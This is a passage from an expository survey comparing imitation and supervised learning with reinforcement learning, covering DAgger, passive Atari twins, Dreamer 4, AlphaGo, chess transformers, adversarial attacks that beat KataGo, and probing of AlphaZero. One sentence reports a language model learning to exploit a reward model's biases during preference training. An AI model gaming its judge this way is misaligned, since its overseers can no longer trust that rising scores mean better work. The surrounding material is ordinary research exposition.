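Their remedy is to let the learner act during training while an expert who knows the hidden fact gives the action he would have chosen. After the learner presses button 1, the expert's answer is still equally likely to be 1 or 0, so the network learns that its own press reveals nothing. This requires an expert to be available during training, and Ortega and colleagues considered getting the same result from recorded demonstrations alone an open problem. They emphasise that the obstacle isn't a shortage of data. Even records containing every possible sequence of actions and payments would mislead the learner if the expert had seen the coin.

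### Small errors over long runs

Imitation learners also fail in games with no hidden information. The steering network that drifts off the road gets the same view as the human driver, but its training data contains no examples of steering back onto the road.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how much worse an imitator can do than the expert it copies. Suppose the imitator chooses wrongly with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert encountered, a run lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs at most 1 unit. The imitator's total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. At a 1 per cent error rate over 100 steps, this comes to $100^2\times0.01=100$, which is the highest possible cost for the whole run, so the bound does not rule out even the worst performance.

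The square arises because a longer run gives an imitator more chances to make a mistake and more steps to spend off course afterwards. In the table, an imitator that never recovers gets every step wrong after its first mistake, while one that always recovers is back on course at the next step.

| Error rate per step | Steps | Expected mistakes, always recovers | Expected mistakes, never recovers |
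|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 1% | 200 | 2 | 114 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |

With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, doubling the length of the run doubles the number of mistakes if the imitator recovers after each one, and nearly quadruples the number if it doesn't.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in which an expert corrects the learner's own runs:

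1. The expert drives, and a network learns to imitate the recorded actions.
2. The network drives, and the expert gives the correct action for each state it reaches.
3. These new examples join all the earlier ones, and training produces a new network from the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the engineers keep the network that does best in testing.

The extra cost is now roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the run if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover at once, $u$ is about 1, and a 1 per cent error rate over 100 steps adds about 1 to the cost instead of up to 100. If a single mistake is fatal, as on a cliff edge, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the guarantee is no better than before. The new $\epsilon$ is also harder to keep small, because it is the error rate in situations the learner reaches,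 which may be stranger than those the expert reaches.

Ross and colleagues compared an ordinary imitator with DAgger in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. The ordinary imitator kept falling off no matter how many laps of human driving it learned from, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the records never showed how to escape once Mario was against one.

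The gain was much smaller in a third test, on recognising handwritten words one letter at a time, where DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent. The network's guess at each letter formed part of its input for the next. But most of that input was the image of the next letter, which a wrong guess didn't affect, so errors had little chance to build up.

Supervised learning can therefore correct compounding errors if the examples come from the learner's own runs. Ortega and colleagues point out that their remedy uses nearly the same procedure for a different purpose. A network wouldn't need DAgger if it copied the kart driver perfectly, but it would still go wrong even if it perfectly copied the coin expert's recorded behaviour.

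### A passive twin

If learning from their own runs matters this much to imitators, it may also matter to RL agents. A 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein suggested a way to find out. They coupled two kittens so that both received the same visual experience but only one controlled it by moving. Only that kitten learned to use its sight properly.

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) set up the same arrangement with DQN agents playing Atari games. An active network played and learned from its own games. A passive twin, with the same design but different starting weights, learned from the same examples in the same order. The twin had more information than the passive kitten, because it received the actions and rewards along with the images. Across 57 games, it still generally failed to learn to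 play well from data that had been enough for the active network. The two networks preferred different actions in more than three quarters of the situations the active network encountered.

Both twins could see the same things, so a hidden coin doesn't explain the result. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute it to actions that the active network rarely took. Suppose that in some position moving left is worth 10 and firing is worth 8, but a network wrongly values firing at 11. If the active network makes this error, it fires, gets less than expected and lowers its estimate. The passive twin would keep the same error until someone let it play, because the records contain hardly any examples of firing in that position.

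They tested this explanation in several ways:

- When the active network took more random actions, its records covered more possibilities and the twin did better relative to it.
- Calculating the twin's learning targets from the active network's estimates narrowed the gap only slightly, so a build-up of the twin's own errors through Q-learning wasn't the main cause.
- When 10 to 20 per cent of the twin's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank a great deal. At 50 per cent it disappeared.

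In one version of the experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues made an exact copy of a trained network. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy continued training on records of that play. In all but the easiest games, the copy's play soon collapsed. It also collapsed when they replaced Q-learning with supervised prediction of the returns, so RL updates can't have caused that failure. The predictions became accurate for actions that were common in the records but went wrong for rare ones, and the policy that relied on them was as bad as before.

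A different kind of supervised training, in which the twin learned to reproduce all the active network's estimates, including those for actions not taken, closed most of the gap, and in some games all of it. The result is close to the perfect supervised copy that philosophers imagine in discussions of RL agents and their mimics. Such copies evidently exist for some games, but copying a network's behaviour well enough to play is not always trivial.

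Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep RL is unstable on almost any fixed set of data. That seems too strong as a general claim about passive learning, because their twins learned from only the most recent million steps of play. The researchers note that earlier work got good results from records of 200 million steps. Giving the twin a longer record slowed its decline but usually didn't prevent it.

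*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains its policy on runs simulated by that model. The passive agents again did worse over 31 tasks, most of them with simulated robots. This happened even though a world model might seem ideal for passive learning, since the way a robot arm responds to its motors doesn't depend on who is controlling it.

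The reason was similar. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, the policy learns to go there. An active agent then actually goes there and collects data that correct the model. A passive agent's policy keeps exploiting the error in imagination, and when the agent finally acts, it ends up in places the records don't cover. In a simple maze, the active agent had visited the typical cell on its final route 650 times during training, while the cells on the passive agents' routes typically appeared only 37 to 55 times in the same records.

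Expert demonstrations alone were not enough for good performance, but adding records of an agent exploring helped considerably. An agent that first trained on fixed records could catch up with the active agent by collecting some experience of its own when its model was predicting badly. This added experience was only about 6 per cent of the size of the records.

However, the learner's own data are useful only if the feedback on them is sound. *CroCo* (2026) compares two ways of training a language model on preferences, both using a separate reward model as the judge. When the judge had scored a fixed set of answers in advance, performance rose by about 0.6 and stayed there. When it scored new answers from the model during training, performance never moved more than 0.2 from the starting point. *CroCo* attributes this to the language model learning to exploit the judge's biases. Playing an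 Atari game exposes an agent's mistaken estimates, whereas a biased judge keeps repeating its own mistakes. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) adds that fresh answers can expose errors that fixed comparisons hide, but only among the answers the model produces.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

The records discussed so far show people who already knew what to do. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on records of someone finding out what to do. They ask whether a system could learn to be a scientist by reading about earlier experiments, and then carry out new ones.

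In the first test, five variables, A to E, influence one another in a pattern that changes with every episode. An expert program sets each variable in turn and observes how the others change. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chooses the best action given what it has found. A network learned to imitate these records by supervised learning alone.

In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then tested the network on new patterns where D was the main influence on E. The network carried out the experiments, found the new connection and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. A network that had only memorised which variables affect which would have left D alone. The tested network's choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had given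 the highest value so far.

A harder version had ten variables, but only five mattered in any episode, and a cue showed the network which five. The network learned to experiment on just those five, even for combinations that had never occurred in training.

This doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the records already contain interventions and their results. Lampinen and colleagues distinguish passive data from observational data. The results of an experiment are still experimental data to someone who only reads about them. The network could also run its own experiments when tested. In a follow-up where it could only watch, it couldn't work out the pattern.

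The records also avoid the problem of the hidden coin, since the expert program starts each episode with no more information than the learner. Suppose we change the coin game so that the coin stays as it fell for ten rounds and the person in the records can't see it either. She presses button 1 and, if she loses, switches to button 0 for the rest of the game. Someone who copies her will lose at most one round in ten. The copier has learned how to find out which way the coin fell, which a player who could see it would never have demonstrated.

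Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had received only self-supervised pre-training. The task was to discover whether colour, shape or texture determined which object in a group earned a reward, by changing one object and seeing what happened. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of the same two properties. The model could experiment and choose correctly in a new case where the answer was the third property, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning as well as actions and results.

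These worlds are small and simple, with few possible experiments, and the networks learned from nearly perfect demonstrations. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to give more robust strategies in general. But their results are a counterexample to the view that a system must investigate causes during training to learn how to investigate them.

### Minecraft from recordings

Dreamer 4 is a test of passive learning on a much larger scale. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) set it the task of obtaining diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the game during training. A player has to gather wood, make progressively better tools and dig for ore. This takes experienced people about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, so small errors have time to build up.

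The training data were 2,541 hours of video of people playing, with a record of what they pressed. A network first learned to predict the next frames from the earlier ones and the player's actions, which gave it a world model. It then learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict when they would complete a task, such as making a pickaxe. Finally, it practised by RL inside its world model, choosing actions, predicting the resulting frames and receiving the rewards it had learned to predict. During this last stage, a penalty kept its policy close to the human one, which limited its opportunity to exploit errors in the world model.

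Hafner and colleagues then let it play 1,000 games of an hour each.

| System | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VPT, an earlier imitator from OpenAI | 270,000 hours of online video, with estimated actions | Made sticks in 53% of games |
| Imitator built on Google's Gemma 3 model | General pre-training, then the recorded play | Made an iron pickaxe in 11% |
| Dreamer 4 | The recorded play, then practice in its world model | Made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found diamonds in 0.7% |

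The system found diamonds in only 0.7 per cent of games, but it was the first to find any with no experience of the real game. After practising in the world model, the network also did better than when it had only imitated the players, and it improved most on the hardest items.

Most of what Dreamer 4 learned about the game came from watching. In a separate test, Hafner and colleagues gave the world model all the video but only 100 hours of recorded actions. On one measure, it gained 85 per cent as much from these as from the full record of actions, and on the other it gained just as much. Another version, trained with actions from only one of the game's three regions, predicted the effects of actions in the other two fairly well, although it had seen those regions only on video. Video alone does not show which changes the player caused, but a fairly small number of examples labelled with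 actions seem to be enough to determine this for a large amount of video.

An earlier version, the DreamerV3 agent that Chen and colleagues used, learned Minecraft by playing it. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every copy trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps, without any human data.

Dreamer 4 probably did better than the passive Atari twins partly because its records contain many mistakes and recoveries. They come from thousands of hours of play by different people, whereas a trained network repeats the same behaviour. The players also saw the same screen as the learner, so they had no obvious information that it lacked. They may still have used information from earlier in the game, since the world model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds. A player who turns back towards a cave she passed five minutes ago is acting on information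 the network doesn't have.

### What more records could fix

Many of the failures come from narrow data. The kart needed examples of recovering near the edge, and the Atari twin needed examples of actions its partner seldom took. Somebody else could have supplied both, but an outsider can't easily know which examples a particular learner will need, because that depends on the mistakes it makes. A learner that acts collects data about its own mistakes, while fixed records have to cover a wide range of possible ones. This is a real disadvantage of learning passively, but it is a matter of quantity, and in the experiments a modest share of the learner's own experience removed much or all of it.

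The hidden coin is different because more records of the same expert never help, but records of someone who pressed at random, or who, like the learner, couldn't see the coin, would be enough. The limit comes from how the recorded person chose, so it doesn't apply to passive learning in general.

No record can show how the coin has fallen today, so the learner has to press a button or be told. The same is true of a system trained by RL if nobody lets it press a button, and a supervised imitator can press one as well as any other system once someone connects it to the machine. The limit depends on what a system can do when it is in use, regardless of how it was trained.

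On this evidence, it matters more whose actions produced the data than whether the feedback was a reward. DAgger, which learns from correct answers on its own runs, largely solved the problem of unfamiliar situations. That problem badly affected the passive twin, which learns from rewards on another agent's runs. The two systems faced different games, so their scores aren't comparable.

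## Go and chess learned both ways

Board games allow a closer comparison because researchers have trained networks on the same game by both methods, in one case using the same network design. Much of this work is on Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Most of the ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 200-point lead should win about three games in four.

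### AlphaGo's two move networks

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, contained both supervised and reinforcement learning networks. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*) first trained a 13-layer network by supervised learning on 30 million positions from an online Go server. In positions it hadn't trained on, its first choice matched the human player's move 57.0 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier result from another group.

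They then made a copy and continued training it by RL. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Its reward was the result of each game, and the update was like REINFORCE. After this training, it won more than 80 per cent of its games against the network it had started from. It also won 85 per cent against Pachi, a program that simulates 100,000 continuations before each move, although the network didn't look ahead at all. The best previous network trained only by supervised learning had won 11 per cent against Pachi.

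The stronger network's match against the imitator shows that training on game results could improve a network that had already learned a great deal from human moves. The match isn't a comparison of RL with supervised learning, because the stronger network had both kinds of training, and more training in total.

The imitator turned out to be more useful in another role. Like AlphaZero, AlphaGo uses its network to guide a search. The weaker, human-trained network did this job better than the stronger one. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best move. The search formula makes this plausible. To each move's estimated value, it adds a bonus proportional to

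$$\frac{P(a)}{1+N(a)}$$

where $P(a)$ is the network's probability for move $a$ and $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose two moves look equally good so far. If the network gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.005, the search tries the first about 190 times before it tries the second. If the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, it gets to the second after a try or two. When the second move is actually the better one, the less decisive network lets the search find this out much sooner.

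AlphaGo also had a value network, which estimated who would win from a given position. When Silver and colleagues trained it on human games, it memorised the results, because neighbouring positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. They then had the RL network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. The error was now 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. Both versions learned by ordinary supervised prediction, so the improvement came from the data, and self-play helped here by supplying as many unrelated examples as the researchers wanted.

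### The same network trained twice

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, used no human games and started from random play. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind (2017) reported a score of 100–0.

That match compares two programs that differ in many ways. For a better comparison, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained a network with the same architecture as the self-play network on human games. They then tested both on professional games that neither had trained on. The human-trained network predicted 54.3 per cent of the moves, and the self-play network predicted 49.0 per cent. But when each network guided a search, the self-play player was beating the human-trained one within the self-play player's first 24 hours of training.

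The 49 per cent is remarkable because a Go player typically has around 250 legal moves to choose from, and this network had never seen a human game. Apparently, about half of professionals' moves can be recovered from the rules and the aim of winning. It is less clear which network better predicted who would win. According to the paper's text, the human-trained network did, but the table lists a larger error for that network, 0.207 against 0.177.

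This is the closest comparison of the two methods in Go, but several things besides the learning signal changed:

- The human games came from an online server and the paper labels them as amateur games, so many of the moves to copy were far from the best.
- Each human example gave one move as correct. Each self-play example gave a probability for every move, based on a search of 1,600 simulated continuations.
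- The human games were a fixed collection, while the self-play games improved along with the network.
- Silver and colleagues gave errors in predicting the winner only a hundredth of their usual weight when training on human games, to stop the network from memorising results.

Both networks used the same loss formula. The self-play player was stronger because RL kept producing better targets for it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a network would play if it learned passively from games as good as AlphaGo Zero's.

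Silver and colleagues came close to testing this, but they were comparing architectures. They trained four networks by supervised learning on the same two million games from an earlier AlphaGo Zero run. Replacing the older AlphaGo architecture with the new one raised playing strength by about 1,200 Elo points. A gap of several hundred points between two systems with different architectures may therefore have little to do with how they learned.

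Another match tested whether it helps to start from human games. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but began by imitating people. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, then lost to a larger AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. The human games evidently gave Master no lasting advantage and may even have held it back, though its hand-designed inputs may also have contributed to the loss.

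AlphaGo Zero learned things in a different order from people. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later preferred variations that professionals hadn't known. But it took surprisingly long to learn to handle ladders, zigzag chases that can run across the whole board and are among the first things beginners learn.

### StarCraft needed human games

The video game StarCraft II is a useful check because it is so unlike Go: players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, seeing only part of the map. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues measured how well DeepMind's AlphaStar played against people in anonymous online games, before and after its RL training.

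The first version, trained only to imitate human players, had an average rating of 3,699 on the game's own scale, above 84 per cent of ranked players. After 44 days of training in the league of past and present opponents, the ratings for the three playable races ranged from 5,835 to 6,275, above 99.8 per cent of players. As with AlphaGo, RL greatly improved a network that had first learned by imitation.

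Unlike in Go, self-play did badly without human data. In smaller tests on one map, the full method reached an Elo rating of 1,540, imitation alone reached 936, and training without human data reached only 149, on a scale where a player that never does anything has 0. Vinyals and colleagues explain why with the example of a network that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts building aircraft and uses them badly, it loses more often, so training makes it less likely to build them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct actions needed to win with aircraft.

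AlphaStar therefore kept using human games throughout its RL training. Training penalized it for departing from the imitator's choices and sometimes rewarded it for following a build order from a human game. The improvement from 3,699 to about 6,000 came from RL combined with constant guidance from human games, so we can't attribute it to either alone.

Vinyals and colleagues trained the imitator mainly on 971,000 games by players rated above 3,500, then on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. The second stage raised its win rate against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent from 87 to 96 per cent, so better examples helped without any reward. Still, the imitator ended up rated about 2,500 points below the players in that second set. One likely reason is that small errors build up over thousands of actions, as they did for the imitators in the kart game. Another is that 16,000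 games may be too few.

### Chess from an engine's scores

Much of these board-game programs' strength comes from search. The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, but its network alone, playing the move it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) asked how well a network could play chess without searching if it learned from a program that does search.

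"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" used the positions from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess, with duplicates removed. For every legal move in each position, the chess engine Stockfish 16 ran for a twentieth of a second and estimated the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single machine about 24 years. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, learned to predict these estimates by supervised learning. The program plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

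The largest version, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. It can't have done this from memory, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data. Its rating against other programs was much lower, at 2,299. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions in which a program would play on, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

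They also ran a tournament between programs, including AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that uses AlphaZero's approach. A "move network" chooses moves directly, and a "value network" scores the position each legal move would produce.

| Player | Source of training | Searches during play | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer | Stockfish's scores | No | 2,299 |
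| AlphaZero's move network | Self-play | No | 1,777 |
| AlphaZero's value network | Self-play | No | 1,992 |
| AlphaZero | Self-play | Yes | 2,470 |
| Leela's move network | Self-play | No | 2,292 |
| Leela's value network | Self-play | No | 2,418 |
| Leela | Self-play | Yes | 2,858 |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | Not trained in this experiment | Yes | 2,711 |

Without search, the supervised network was much stronger than AlphaZero's networks, about level with Leela's move network and weaker than Leela's value network. None of these comparisons isolates the training method. AlphaZero's network is a tenth the size of the supervised one, and its designers built it to guide a search. A supervised transformer with 9 million weights, a third as many as AlphaZero's, scored 2,025, about the same as AlphaZero's value network. AlphaZero and Leela also receive the history of the game, while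 the transformers receive little more than the current position.

Later work on Leela confirms that self-play can also produce a strong player that doesn't search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, describes transformers designed for chess. Ruoss and colleagues report that these beat their own general-purpose transformers of similar size while using less computation. One of the Leela networks found the only drawing move in a type of position that the best conventional engines misjudge. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that another Leela network, BT4, plays at grandmaster level using its move network alone.

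Ruoss and colleagues' program plays without search except in some completely winning positions, where it relies on Stockfish. Stockfish had labelled every forced checkmate 100 per cent, whether it took three moves or ten, so the labels gave the network no basis for preferring the quicker win. Because the network chose each move afresh, it could switch between winning plans without completing any. The researchers therefore had Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when the network rated all five above 99 per cent and Stockfish's evaluation agreed.

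### What the labels supplied

One objection to this experiment is that the network didn't need to learn from consequences because Stockfish had already worked them out. When a sacrifice wins the queen back five moves later, Stockfish finds this by searching ahead, and the label records a high chance of winning. The network learns to predict that number without following the five moves.

This is correct, and it limits what the experiment shows, because supervised learning didn't discover strong chess on its own. But the result still counts against the idea that a network has to play to become strong. This one never made a move during training, yet it generalised to positions that were not in the training set. It did need information about the consequences of moves, but another program's calculations provided enough. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*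 (2025) trained a similar network on labels from Stockfish 17, tested it on positions unlike those in its training data, and reports that it could combine what it had learned in new ways.

The largest transformer finished about 400 points below the version of Stockfish that labelled its data, and Ruoss and colleagues think this kind of training is unlikely to produce a player much stronger than its teacher. AlphaZero doesn't have this limit because its own search keeps improving its labels, which gives RL an advantage in ability here.

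Ruoss and colleagues' smaller experiments separate the effects of data from those of the training method more cleanly, because they all use supervised learning. One network learned only to predict Stockfish's best move, as an ordinary imitator would. Another learned Stockfish's scores for individual moves, including bad ones. With 40 million examples each, the second network was about 250 points stronger. Unlike the imitator, it had learned how much worse the alternatives were. The passive Atari players had benefited from the same kind of extra information.

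The mix of training positions mattered even more. A network solved 49.9 per cent of the test puzzles when it was trained on positions as often as they occurred in human games, and 83.3 per cent when every distinct position was equally likely to be selected. The labels, architecture and learning method were the same in both cases. Human games often repeat the same openings, so a network trained on positions as often as they occur spends much of its training on a few common ones.

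### A blind spot in KataGo

Playing strength is an average over the opponents a system happens to meet. An opponent that looks for weaknesses is a harder test, and self-play should prepare a system for it. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began testing it this way. It learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and is far stronger than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent played KataGo repeatedly and learned only from its own side of the games. It could query KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves, but it had no access to the weights.

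The first attack won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass when it was behind under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues stopped this attack completely by adding a simple rule against passing too early. They then trained another opponent, which found a more serious weakness.

It works roughly as follows:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a large ring of connected stones.
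2. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
3. The attacker fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures all of it, which decides the game.

For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

The attack won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Searching further helped, but the search relied on a network that misjudged the positions the search reached.

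The attacker is a poor Go player that amateurs beat easily, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues point out that this doesn't fit Czarnecki's spinning-top picture, which had suggested that such cycles become rare among highly skilled players.

People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without computer help. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way. Defending against the attack is much easier than using it, because an experienced player can quickly explain to a novice what to watch for.

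### Why self-play had missed it

In self-play, both sides use the same network, so both misjudge the ring. Suppose the network gives an ordinary move a 50 per cent chance of winning and the first move of a ring attack only 1 per cent, because it wrongly rates the ring as safe. The search will spend nearly all its effort on the ordinary move. Even if the program starts the attack by chance, it has to continue for dozens of moves that the network rates as hopeless. Otherwise the ring survives, and the result seems to confirm that rings are safe.

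Unlike the passive Atari players, KataGo generated its own data, but the data still had a gap, because playing can correct errors only in positions that the play reaches. On-policy data are good for exposing mistakes a system makes against its usual opponents, but they may reveal nothing about mistakes that only an unusual opponent would exploit.

Robinson's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes exact best replies, which no one can calculate against a Go program. Self-play training searches for good replies by gradual improvement, and KataGo's training never found this one.

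### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of removing the weakness, training new attackers against each defended program.

The first defence, which KataGo's developer had already introduced, was to start well under 1 per cent of the self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced the network's architecture. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the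 board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play until it could compete with professionals.

| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new ring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in self-play, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
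| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did work against known attacks. During the nine rounds, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the attacker it was training against in more than 95 per cent of games. But a new attacker could succeed by changing the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. To a human player, these variations are nearly the same and no harder to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned about particular kinds of ring without learning in general that a ring can be captured like any other group. Another attacker found a completely different weakness in the December 2023 version. This attacker got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

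The defences also increased the computation needed for attacks. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round version won only 4 per cent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move instead of 512. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually remove the weakness, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

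Since the vision transformer failed too, they consider self-play a likely cause, though they say the problem may lie in deep learning more generally. Every program they attacked had learned by self-play, so the experiments can't show whether a network trained on human games or on an engine's scores would be safer. Such a network may not be safer, because image classifiers trained by supervised learning have a similar, well-known weakness, in which small, deliberate changes to a picture make them give the wrong label. Ruoss and colleagues also admit that someone who played their chess network repeatedly might find ways to beat it.

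The attackers learned by RL, from experience against KataGo. This supports Sutton, because a learner with the right opponent found in a few weeks of play a weakness that nobody had found in years of public use. The results count only against the hope that an agent's own copy is a good enough opponent. One alternative is a league like AlphaStar's, which includes agents trained specifically to exploit others, and both Wang's and Tseng's groups recommend trying such methods in Go. It is unknown whether the league made AlphaStar hard to exploit, because it played anonymously online and nobody could study it and prepare a strategy against it.

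A person who loses a large ring this way will probably be more careful in the next game, but KataGo's weights don't change between games, so the same trick can beat it repeatedly. Tseng and colleagues suggest defending the program by updating it while opponents attack it, which would give it the continual learning that Sutton says language models lack.

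## What the trained networks contain

KataGo's games show that it misjudges large rings, but they don't show what it calculates when it does. Turner argued that researchers should examine a network's internals before calling it an agent, and they now have some methods for doing this. If RL produces plans or world models that supervised training doesn't, these methods could reveal them.

### Finding information and finding its use

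A network calculates its output in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. The main part of AlphaZero's network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each. Nobody can tell what the activations mean just by looking at them.

A linear probe tests whether a layer carries a particular piece of information, such as whether the player to move can capture the enemy queen. Researchers label a large set of positions with the right answer and record the layer's activations $z_1, z_2, \dots$ for each. They then look for weights that turn the activations into the answer:

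$$g(z)=\sigma(w_1z_1+w_2z_2+\cdots+b)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe is accurate on new positions, the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

A good score can still be misleading. The probe may compute the answer itself, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on the raw input or on an untrained network. It may also detect something that is merely correlated with the queen being in danger. The network also may not use the information. For example, AlphaZero's input includes a count of the moves played so far, and a probe could find this count in an early layer even if the later layers didn't depend on it.

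To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change the activations that carry it and see how the output changes. In such a causal intervention, they might add the probe's weights to the activations, so that the network behaves as if the queen could be captured, or set some activations to zero. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) warn in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that this can fail too, because the altered activations may be unlike any the network normally produces, and the later layers may then output nonsense.

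### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath's group used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which had learned without human games. They took concepts from the components of the evaluation function in the chess engine Stockfish 8 and added 116 of their own, such as forks and pins. They tested every layer at many stages of training.

AlphaZero's network contained many of the concepts. One probe predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an $r^2$ above 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. This probe did very badly early in training, began to improve after about 16,000 training steps and levelled off by 128,000. Many other concepts began to appear at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A probe for whether the opponent was threatening checkmate became more accurate from layer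 to layer, which suggests that the network computes at least one move of the opponent's play without search.

In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of a queen exchange. AlphaZero's network apparently anticipates the capture, whereas Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to because Stockfish extends its search to the end of an exchange. But McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure only correlation.

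Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, added behavioural tests to probing in their study of AlphaZero-style networks for Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling six-sided cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. Beginners learn early on about the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other and the pieces connect. For each such concept, the researchers trained probes and built 100 positions that the network could win only by playing the moves the concept called for.

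By the end of training, the network could use all the connecting patterns to win. It had more trouble with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and still wasted moves on them in about a quarter of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that this is because training on the game's result doesn't penalise a wasted move if the network wins anyway.

Behaviour also began to improve before probe accuracy did. The search seems to find a pattern first, and the network then learns it by training to match the search. The study didn't include interventions, so it doesn't show that the network uses the information the probes found to win these positions.

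### Concepts that people didn't have

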